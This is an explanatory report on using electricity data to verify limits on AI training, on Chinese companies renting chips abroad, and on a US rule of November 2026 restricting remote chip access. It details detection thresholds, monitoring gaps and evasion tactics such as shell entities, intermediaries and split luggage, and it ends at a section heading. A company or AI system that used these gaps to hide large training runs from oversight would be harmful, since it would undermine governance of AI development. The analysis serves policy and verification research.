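# Moving Large AI Training Runs to Countries Outside Power Monitoring

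## What power monitoring can see, and where nobody has to report

Companies train their largest AI models by running tens of thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, continuously for weeks or months. A training run of this size draws tens or hundreds of megawatts. Because that much electricity use is hard to overlook, several researchers have proposed power-based verification, which uses electricity data to check whether a state or company keeps to agreed limits on AI training.

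A utility records electricity data under the law of one country, but a developer can rent computers in another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, mentions that developers can rent data centers in other jurisdictions to get around verification that relies on the location of chips or on tracing their shipment. Renting abroad could also make power data less useful. How much less depends on what the host state (the country where the data center stands) collects, what it shares and whom it lets in.

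No treaty limiting training runs is in force. The studies discussed below propose checks for agreements that nobody has signed, so the monitoring regime that a relocated run would escape is partly a proposal. The existing rules are some energy-reporting laws, written for other purposes, and US export controls on AI chips.

### Why a training run shows up in electricity data

A data center full of busy AI chips draws nearly as much power at three in the morning as at noon, while offices and shops use more by day. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of enforcement proposals, describes the pattern an analyst would look for in utility records as a high, continuous, flat load.

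A data center also leaves evidence before anyone switches on a chip. It must apply to the grid operator for a connection, which often triggers upgrades to transmission lines or substations, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a 2026 Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Belle and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, compares the power needs of large AI sites with those of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, whose transmission lines are visible even on public satellite images.

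The number of megawatts depends on the chips. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws 700 watts by itself, so 100,000 of them would draw 70 MW. A working data center would draw more, because its servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put a data center with 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip, which comes to 120 MW for 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder 1 kW per chip, which would give 100 MW, so the first estimate is 20% higher than the second even though the chip's specifications are public.

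Newer chips need more power each. Nvidia's GB300 comes in systems of 72 chips that draw about 140 kW, which gives, for 100,000 chips:

- 100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,389 systems
- 1,389 × 140 kW ≈ 194 MW

The 194 MW covers only the power that reaches the computers. The site also needs power for cooling and loses some in transformers and power supplies. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. With a PUE of 1.18, the same 100,000 chips need 194 × 1.18, or about 230 MW, at the site boundary, where the utility's meter would normally be. Scher and Thiergart equate 6 MW with roughly 5,500 American homes, so 230 MW is equivalent to about 210,000 homes. Over ninety days, the site would use about 500 gigawatt-hours.

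A verifier has to do this calculation in reverse, estimating the number of chips from the meter reading, and the result is less certain. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers, according to Tanner and colleagues, while the worst grade on a planned EU label starts above 1.9. Across that range, a reading of 230 MW could mean anything from 211 MW of computing (about 109,000 GB300s) down to 121 MW (about 62,000). A PUE of 1.9 would be very poor for a new AI site, and anyone who knew the cooling system could narrow the range a lot. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. If the building held H100s, 230 MW at a PUE of 1.18 would mean about 162,000 of them at 1.2 kW each, and those would do much less computing than 100,000 GB300s.

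Chips also need less power for the same computation every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year, a pace at which a fixed amount of computation needs only a quarter of the power after three years. They also cite a gain of about three times a year in what developers get out of each operation, due to better training methods. A megawatt threshold meant to stop anyone from reaching a given level of capability would therefore soon be out of date. The biggest runs, however, keep growing. The AI company Anthropic estimated that training a single frontier model would take 5 gigawatts by 2027, a figure that Tanner and colleagues repeat. Power data will probably remain good at revealing frontier developers but get worse at revealing those a few years behind.

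Even an accurate power reading doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but that it blends in with many others. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, most of which presumably don't train AI, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run steadily at full capacity. Far fewer facilities draw 200 MW, but they still include AI data centers that do no training. Inference, or running a finished model for its users, takes as much as 80 to 90% of AI computing by some estimates in Tanner and colleagues' briefing.

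Finer measurements might separate the two. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that in simulations, a passive meter at the facility could pick out large training runs if it sampled at least twice a second. A monthly utility bill doesn't include such frequent readings, so somebody has to install the meter at the site.

### Three ways to get the data

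The simplest source of power data is a disclosure rule, which legally requires a data center or utility to report electricity use or capacity. The host state's legislature has to pass the rule, and a regulator has to collect and check the reports. For anyone abroad to benefit, the government must then publish the figures or pass them on. Because operators report their own numbers, the quality of the data depends on whether the regulator compares them with the utility's.

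States could instead share the data under an agreement, by forming a monitoring coalition whose members monitor large AI computation on their territory and share the results. A member would have to order its utilities to release records and perhaps let the coalition install its own meters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. This seems right for an ordinary commercial data center, since a monthly total of electricity use reveals very little about the model inside. It's less convincing for data centers that run a government's classified networks, which Scher and Thiergart worry about.

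Gathering intelligence on power use doesn't require the host state's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a passive method that uses grid data obtained through espionage and an active one that uses devices to measure activity on the grid. It classes both as national technical means, the arms-control term for ways to monitor another state without its consent, such as satellites. As a precedent, it cites economic researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

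Koopmanschap and Barten instead classify power monitoring as requiring the utility's cooperation, and satellites as the unilateral tool. The two papers refer to different sources of data, and the difference is large for a run that has moved abroad. The verifier gets billing records if the host state cooperates. Otherwise it has only images and whatever its spies can get, and that evidence is harder to use in public. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, list difficulty of verification by third parties among the disadvantages of national intelligence.

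### How the studies rate power monitoring

None of these authors would base an agreement on power data alone. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, five of which count as national technical means: energy monitoring, remote sensing, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. They argue that an analyst who knows how much energy reaches a data center can in principle estimate how many operations it performs, but that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

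Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical, and recommend tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centers. One reason is that developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, and a site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, which is in their view too little to be useful for detection. They also cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-center power went to things other than AI, so a search based on electricity use would mostly find buildings of no interest. Chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain with fewer than twenty relevant factories. These arguments assume a well-resourced state that is determined to cheat. A company that rents a 200 MW site abroad because power is cheap there is much easier to detect, and Scher and Thiergart accept that watching data centers may be enough when the situation is not very adversarial.

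Baker and colleagues look for methods that could each verify compliance independently. They find six "layers": security features on the chip, devices that tap the network between chips, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensor layer includes power meters inside the data center, which are used to check that the declared computing adds up to the expected total. They list a site's overall power draw only as a supplement, along with satellite images, because the information is too coarse to settle whether the site is training or serving a model.

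Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Five include power monitoring, six include satellite surveillance, seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. These counts measure popularity rather than effectiveness, which they also assessed. They divide enforcement into keeping known sites compliant, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden capacity, and they conclude that the last fails first as sites shrink. Sites of roughly 10 MW or more remain mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection degrades sharply.

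*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is the most optimistic of the group. It finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its scheme depends on special hardware in the data centers and on a separate data center that the parties have verified together.

The studies agree fairly well that electricity use helps to find a large site but is poor evidence of what happens inside. Finding out more is harder when the site is abroad, because the more ambitious schemes depend on inspectors, sensors and network taps, which all require the host state to let somebody in. A refusal would hinder chip tracking and intelligence less. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only technical feasibility, and they concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "may bind earlier than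 technical limits". Those frictions are most of the problem when training moves abroad.

### Disclosure rules in late 2026

The European Union has the clearest duty to report, set out in its Energy Efficiency Directive and detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the duty covers every data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing power, and operators must report by 15 May each year, generally on the previous calendar year. Any large training run in the EU would exceed that threshold, and our 100,000 GB300s would exceed it nearly 400 times over.

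Yet the rule is poorly suited to verification, because legislators wrote it to improve energy efficiency. A training run that lasted from January to March 2026 would be reported only as part of an annual total due in May 2027, more than a year after the model was complete. The reports are also mostly secret. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the Commission may disclose the data only as totals for a member state or the whole EU, and that Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and the member states to maintain confidentiality.

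Article 12 of the directive itself, however, obliges member states to make data centers publish information on their energy performance, according to the explanatory text of a draft regulation by the European Commission (2026). The industry association EUDCA says that the directive calls for publication of each facility's owner, operator, municipality and performance indicators, while the delegated regulation treats individual reports as commercially confidential. It adds that what the public can see depends on how each member state has written the directive into its own law. One EU country could publish a data center's individual figures while another includes them only in a national total.

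On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme with an electronic label for each site, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) gives 15 August 2027 as the expected date for the first labels. In an earlier draft of the annexes (European Commission, 2026), the label named the data center, its type, its operator and its location. That would help a verifier list sites, but it would help less with measuring them, because the label grades PUE and water use, which are both ratios, so a 1 MW site and a 300 MW site can earn the same grade. Everything else that operators report about an individual site stays confidential under the draft, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

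Another European duty applies to the model rather than the building. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, and Tanner and colleagues report that legal analysts read this as including the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The duty could cover a model trained outside Europe if the company wants to sell it in Europe. However, the company supplies the energy figure itself, and the EU's AI Office has no foreign meter readings to check it against.

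Tanner and colleagues treat these European laws as exceptions. Elsewhere, they write, technology companies face "few, if any" requirements to disclose the energy used to train their models in a consistent and verifiable way, and most international frameworks are voluntary. For the United States, their briefing draws on national estimates and voluntary company disclosures. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and projected between 325 and 580 for 2028, a range too wide to have come from a reliable register of sites. Microsoft's sustainability report gives company-wide growth without saying which facilities account for it. The government count of cryptocurrency mines suggests that federal statisticians can assemble a list of large loads if they try. The briefing is about international frameworks, so it does not rule out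 reporting requirements in individual American states.

The same caution applies to the countries discussed most often as destinations for relocated training runs. A general statement about technology companies does not show that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Indonesia or Malaysia lacks a reporting rule or publishes no site-level figures. Malaysia is preparing a disclosure law. Verifiers need to check each of the others separately, and until they have, they would do well to plan for having no public site-level data there without treating that assumption as a finding.

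### Three gaps that relocation can exploit

Even in a country with no reporting requirement, somebody usually knows how much power a large site uses. A grid operator can't supply 230 MW to a customer without knowing about it, and it bills the customer for that power. A true absence of data is most likely where a site generates its own electricity, or where no regulator has ever asked for the utility's records. This gap is the easiest to close, because it takes only an ordinary national law, and the host state has its own reasons to pass one, such as avoiding blackouts.

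More often the data exist, but nobody is required to share them. The EU's database, for example, contains what a foreign verifier would want, but the law keeps the site-level entries confidential. When a training run leaves the EU today, outside verifiers therefore lose only an annual report that they mostly could not have read. They would lose much more if a monitoring coalition existed and the run moved to a holdout state, one that could host large runs but has not joined. Only an agreement that the host state wants can close this gap.

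A state that reports power data does not necessarily allow inspections. Suppose a host state collects power data from every site and sends them abroad each month. The recipients would know that a certain building draws 230 MW, but not whether it trains a new model or answers questions for millions of users. To find out, they would need a fast power meter on site, sensors among the servers, or inspectors. Many states willing to share monthly power data might refuse all three, and no treaty obliges them to admit anyone.

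## Chinese companies training models in rented data centers abroad

Several Chinese companies have already moved training runs abroad because a rule about chips, rather than electricity, made training at home harder. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may ship to China, so Chinese developers rented the chips in other countries. Leasing makes relocation fairly easy because the developer doesn't have to build a data center or own any chips in the host country. It signs a contract, sends its data, and brings the finished model home.

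### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

The Financial Times reported the best-known case in November 2025, in an article The Irish Times also published as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had increased steadily since the US government moved in April 2025 to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese demand had fed a boom in data centers in Singapore and Malaysia. The article gives no addresses, chip counts or power figures for the data centers.

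The report relies on only two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. It became more credible when a named executive later linked his company's training to computers outside China. After the United States restricted this kind of leasing in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule would leave Chinese companies with less advanced computing, regardless of when they had started leasing or building abroad. He expected it to affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

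Until then, the leases were legal because non-Chinese companies owned and operated the data centers and kept the chips. US export controls applied to shipping chips, and the Chinese customers only used them remotely. The Biden administration had designed its "diffusion rule" partly to close this loophole, but the Trump administration scrapped the rule in 2025. One Singapore-based operator told the Financial Times that it was "an obvious choice to come here."

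Accounts differ on which chips the two companies rented. The Financial Times text doesn't name a model, saying only that many of the region's data centers have high-end Nvidia products similar to those used by big American companies. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, while TechSpot names families related to the H100 and the older A100. The H20 seems unlikely, because a company that could rent stronger chips abroad had little reason to go there for H20s. The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and was better suited to inference than to training. Semafor may have confused the chip whose restriction prompted the move with the chips the companies rented abroad.

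Besides chips, Malaysia offered cheap electricity and stable relations with China, according to analysts quoted in The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). But DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and it continued to train its models in China. This suggests that cheap electricity was not the main reason other companies went abroad, since DeepSeek had the same incentive to leave.

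Chinese rules also pushed companies to train abroad. Regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centers, according to a report by The Information summarized in Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. But another rule bars companies from moving private data out of China, so when a client wants a model customized on such data, the training has to happen there.

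### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

The Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes one of these moves. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer, which the report doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers carried the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

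Some retellings overstate the amount of data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports 80 terabytes per drive and a total of 4.8 petabytes, which is sixty times too much. In the Journal's text, 80 terabytes is the total, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size for a portable drive.

Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard once the data had left the country. They later brought back several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

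This company hid some of what it was doing. In July 2024 it had used the same data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors. Its engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, after using only one the year before. Malaysia's government responded to the story by checking it, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

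It is unclear whether the company broke any rule. The Trump administration had dropped the diffusion rule, but in May 2025 it warned US companies to take steps to keep customers from training Chinese models on American chips. Huang and Lin write that the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the Chinese user make it hard to tell whether anyone is violating US rules or guidance.

Electricity data would have been little help in finding this run. With eight chips per server, a common design, 300 servers hold 2,400 chips. If they were H100s at 1.2 kW each, they drew about 3 MW. That is half of what Scher and Thiergart consider too little to be useful for detection. The property company Jones Lang LaSalle put total data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2,000 MW that year.

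### Tencent's chips in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent's arrangement is larger. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software into AI data centers, had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one customer. According to Wccftech's account of the report, the contracts cover a "significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent.

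The deal for Tencent to use Datasection's data centers consists of two three-year contracts, according to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a repost that summarizes a Financial Times story. One contract, worth $406 million, covers a site near Osaka with 5,000 B200 chips. The other, worth $800 million, covers a site in Sydney that starts with 10,000 of the newer B300s. Together they are worth $1.206 billion. DIGITIMES gives the same chip counts for Datasection's purchases. Descriptions of the deal are often simplified. For example, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider.

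With the conversion used earlier for Nvidia's 72-chip systems, the power for all 15,000 chips comes to:

- 15,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 208 systems
- 208 × 140 kW ≈ 29 MW for the computers
- 29 MW × 1.18 ≈ 34 MW at the site boundary

The conversion is approximate because Datasection bought eight-chip servers rather than 72-chip systems, and the B200s probably draw somewhat less power than the B300s. But it agrees well with the one published figure. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports about 20 MW for the 10,000 B300s in the first phase in Sydney, and the conversion gives 19.4 MW before cooling.

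But no single meter would show the full 34 MW, because about 11 MW would be in Osaka and 23 MW in Sydney. The Sydney site was not due to start until July 2026, so when the story was published, Tencent's only visible load was the Osaka site. That site is just above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten still expect to detect most data centers.

### Would electricity data have identified Tencent?

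Utility records would almost certainly not identify Tencent as the user of the chips in Sydney. The building belongs to DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a property trust. Datasection operates the chips and sells the computing through a Tokyo intermediary, NauNau Japan, to a customer it won't name. The electricity bill presumably goes to the building's owner or to Datasection. Tencent is at the far end of a chain of commercial contracts that don't appear in a utility's records.

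Datasection had announced that its chips would serve "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers". A person familiar with the matter had learned from business dealings in Japan that this was Tencent, according to a Barron's report summarized in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Company accounts would also have been more useful to an investigator than a power meter. NauNau Japan accounted for 30.5 billion of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue in the year to March 2026, so the investigator would at least have known whom to question next.

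A rented site can also change users while its power use stays the same. Datasection can cancel its contracts if US or Chinese rules tighten, and its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said that replacing a customer might mean stopping operations for about a week. A utility would see a short dip, then the same load as before. Huang and Lin describe a Beijing company that took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia originally meant for an American cloud provider, a switch that would not have appeared in electricity data.

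Even a power meter that takes readings often enough to detect a training run wouldn't show whose run it was. If an agreement limits how much computing each company may use, the verifier has to get the customer's name from the data center's owner or an intermediary. Electricity data could still help by showing which owners to ask.

### How large these cases are

According to Tan, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center for financial and scientific models. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. In March 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for more than $2.5 billion. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes these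 as 500 systems of 72 chips each.

| User | Place | Chips | Estimated power at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese developer | Malaysia | about 2,400 (assuming 8 per server) | 3 MW |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5 MW |
| Tencent (reported) | Osaka | 5,000 | 11 MW |
| Tencent (reported) | Sydney | 10,000 at first | 23 MW |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 83 MW |

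All five together would draw about 125 MW, a little over half of what the 100,000-chip run in the previous section needs at one site. The largest may never be finished, because bankers began to reassess the financing of Aolani's chips after the US rule of November 2026, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. ByteDance also meant to use the site partly to serve customers, so not all of the 83 MW would have gone to training.

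These are only the cases that reporters could quantify. ChinaTalk estimates that by 2026 Chinese companies could remotely use chips equivalent to about a million H100s (the range is 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than a third of all the AI computing available to them. If the chips were all H100s, a million would draw about 1.2 gigawatts before cooling. Utilities record that consumption, but the estimate's upper bound is still three times its lower one, mainly because nobody outside the cloud companies knows which customers are Chinese.

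ChinaTalk doubts that much of this computing power is useful for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant sites. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance, and the reasoning seems weak. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, so the connection to China matters little once the training data has arrived. A reader's comment under the article makes the same objection and suggests that Chinese limits on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle.

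Some of the access could last for years. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Datasection's terms are three years with an option for two more. Both are far longer than a training run. If an agreement took effect during such a lease, the host state would have to decide whether to override the foreign developer's contract.

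### Moving for chips and moving to avoid monitoring

According to the reports on these companies, they went abroad to get access to chips. None of the reports mentions electricity reporting as a motive, and there was no power-based verification to avoid at the time. We therefore can't infer from these cases that companies would move to avoid it. The cases do show that a developer with a good enough reason can move a run abroad within months and find someone there to rent it computers.

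Tan comes closest to describing a monitoring motive. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States, and he thinks they most likely preferred other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. He offers no direct evidence for this, and he is describing surveillance of cloud providers rather than of power lines. But if he is right, developers already consider who can monitor a site when choosing between sites that have the chips.

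A company that wanted to avoid monitoring would also have fewer places to go. Tencent's chips are in Japan and Australia, close US allies that would plausibly join a monitoring coalition. These countries are excellent places to rent chips, but they would be poor choices for a company that wanted to exceed an agreed limit. That company would have to find a country outside the coalition with enough chips, enough power and an owner willing to keep quiet.

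Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had little need for secrecy as long as leasing was legal. Tencent called its use of cloud services "transparent and legal", and Ishihara said that Datasection had obtained approval from the US Commerce Department and Nvidia. Companies will probably be less open about leasing once it is illegal. Industry insiders say that since the November rule, Chinese AI companies have been exploring data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China. The insiders also say that such arrangements are risky and that clusters big enough to train new models will be hard to find.

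## The United States rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The rule that Martin Lau expected to disrupt Tencent's training schedule is titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of AI chips. BIS (2026) announced that the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries."

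The rule regulates chips and customers rather than electricity. It still matters for relocated training runs because it applies to data centers worldwide, including those in countries that impose no reporting duties.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

A supplier needs a BIS license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center if it knows that the data center will give certain foreign companies remote access to computing power above a set threshold, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold is 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran,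 North Korea and 18 others as embargoed.

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work with several lengths, the highest product counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. For the H100, the threshold works out like this:

- 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip
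- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- 760 × 1.2 kW ≈ 0.9 MW for the computers
- 0.9 MW × 1.18 ≈ 1.1 MW at the site boundary

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives the rounder figure of 750 chips, which would also draw about 1 MW. Nvidia advertises roughly 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60,000 TPP, for each of its newer GB300 chips, so 200 of them reach the threshold while drawing less than half a megawatt, including cooling.

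Nobody searching the grid for training runs would notice a load of 1 MW, which is a tenth of the load Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. A disclosure rule can cover smaller loads than a search can find. The EU's 500 kW threshold would cover the 760 H100s but narrowly miss the 200 GB300s.

The threshold is also far below the computing power used for a frontier training run. The 100,000 GB300s in the earlier example total 6 billion TPP, 500 times the limit. With 760 H100s, a company would need more than thirty years to do what 100,000 of them do in ninety days, though it could still fine-tune models or train small ones. All the leases in the previous section's table exceed the threshold. If the 2,400 chips that the unnamed Chinese developer rented in Malaysia were H100s, they total about 38 million TPP.

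### Linked sites and recommender systems

The November rule counts linked sites together, whereas a power meter measures only one site of a training run split over several. The 12 million TPP can be at one data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. To apply this provision, BIS has to find out how an operator's sites are connected, which electricity bills don't show.

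It's less clear whether several Chinese customers count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies" in the restricted countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to "a" company. If each customer counts separately, a data center could serve a dozen small Chinese firms without a license. Morrison Foerster recommends that the industry submit comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the computing power, so a later version may settle this.

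Computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content based on how users behave, doesn't count. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. Holland & Knight notes that the computing must serve recommendation exclusively, and that anyone who relies on the exemption must file an online report. No one could confirm that report from a utility bill, and even a fast power meter might not be enough, because the load from training a recommender system might look much like that from training a language model.

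### What suppliers have to ask

Electricity data would not have shown that Tencent was behind Datasection's contracts. The November rule makes the chip supplier responsible for finding out who is behind such contracts. According to Holland & Knight, the supplier must get enough information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot defend itself by staying ignorant.

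Lawyers disagree about what the rule means when a data center can't or won't answer. Holland & Knight and Katten write that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day and National Law Review (2026) describe the missing answer as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A supplier that ships without an answer takes a serious risk under either reading, but the second leaves more room to resolve the doubt with information from other sources.

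According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the license requirement also extends to data centers whose non-Chinese customers train "SI" models for a Chinese company or provide such models to one. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order now directs US agencies to use instead of AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).) Read literally, this would cover a data center in Malaysia that rents chips to a European developer who sells the finished model to a single Chinese client.

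The duties continue after delivery. According to National Law Review, a data center's owner or operator needs authorization from BIS if the data center later starts renting its installed chips to a Chinese company above the threshold. For example, a Beijing company took over an American provider's planned lease on 200 servers in Malaysia. With eight H100s per server, that lease comes to about 25 million TPP, so the same swap would need a license today.

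### Which parts are in force

BIS published the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November, and it became binding the same day. Earlier reports were correct when written, but they make the rule sound like a plan. On 16 November, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described what it "would" do. Two days later, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that BIS had not yet published it.

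The rule is an "interim final rule," which means that the agency takes public comments after the rule has taken effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) confirms that the comment period does not delay compliance. Suppliers with shipments already on the way get an extra 30 days, and data centers that already serve restricted companies get an extra 90.

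| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The new license requirements take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | The grace period for shipments on the way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centers already serving restricted companies above the threshold need a license to continue |

A data center that misses the February date will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. That puts its next delivery of chips at risk, but the chips it already has keep working. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

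BIS also claims that some of these leases were never legal. Since late 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says the industry assumed that renting was allowed because the rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service. BIS had encouraged this assumption with earlier advice, quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for companies headquartered in China but did not require bona fide data-center operators to stop using their chips.

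In the new preamble, BIS takes a stricter position, stating that the 2023 requirement always applied if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises violators to disclose their violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, and a company that had relied on the earlier advice would have a decent argument. The leases in the previous section were legal as most people understood the rules at the time, but their operators can no longer be sure that BIS agrees.

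### Licenses for five countries

BIS now also requires a license for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. It cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how well a country's export controls work and how closely the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, which gives these governments a reason to cooperate. BIS can add countries and has separate provisions for the United Arab Emirates.

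Recipients headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries don't need this license, but they remain subject to the worldwide rule on Chinese customers. The supplier must also send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

These reports could help considerably in estimating power use. If they showed 100,000 GB300s going to one site in Malaysia, BIS could expect the site to draw about 230 MW at full load, without asking the local utility. The reports would arrive much sooner than the EU's annual energy figures and would also remove uncertainty about which chips are in the building. But they cover deliveries, so they can't show when the chips run or what they compute. They also go only to BIS, so a monitoring coalition would need the US government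 to share them.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

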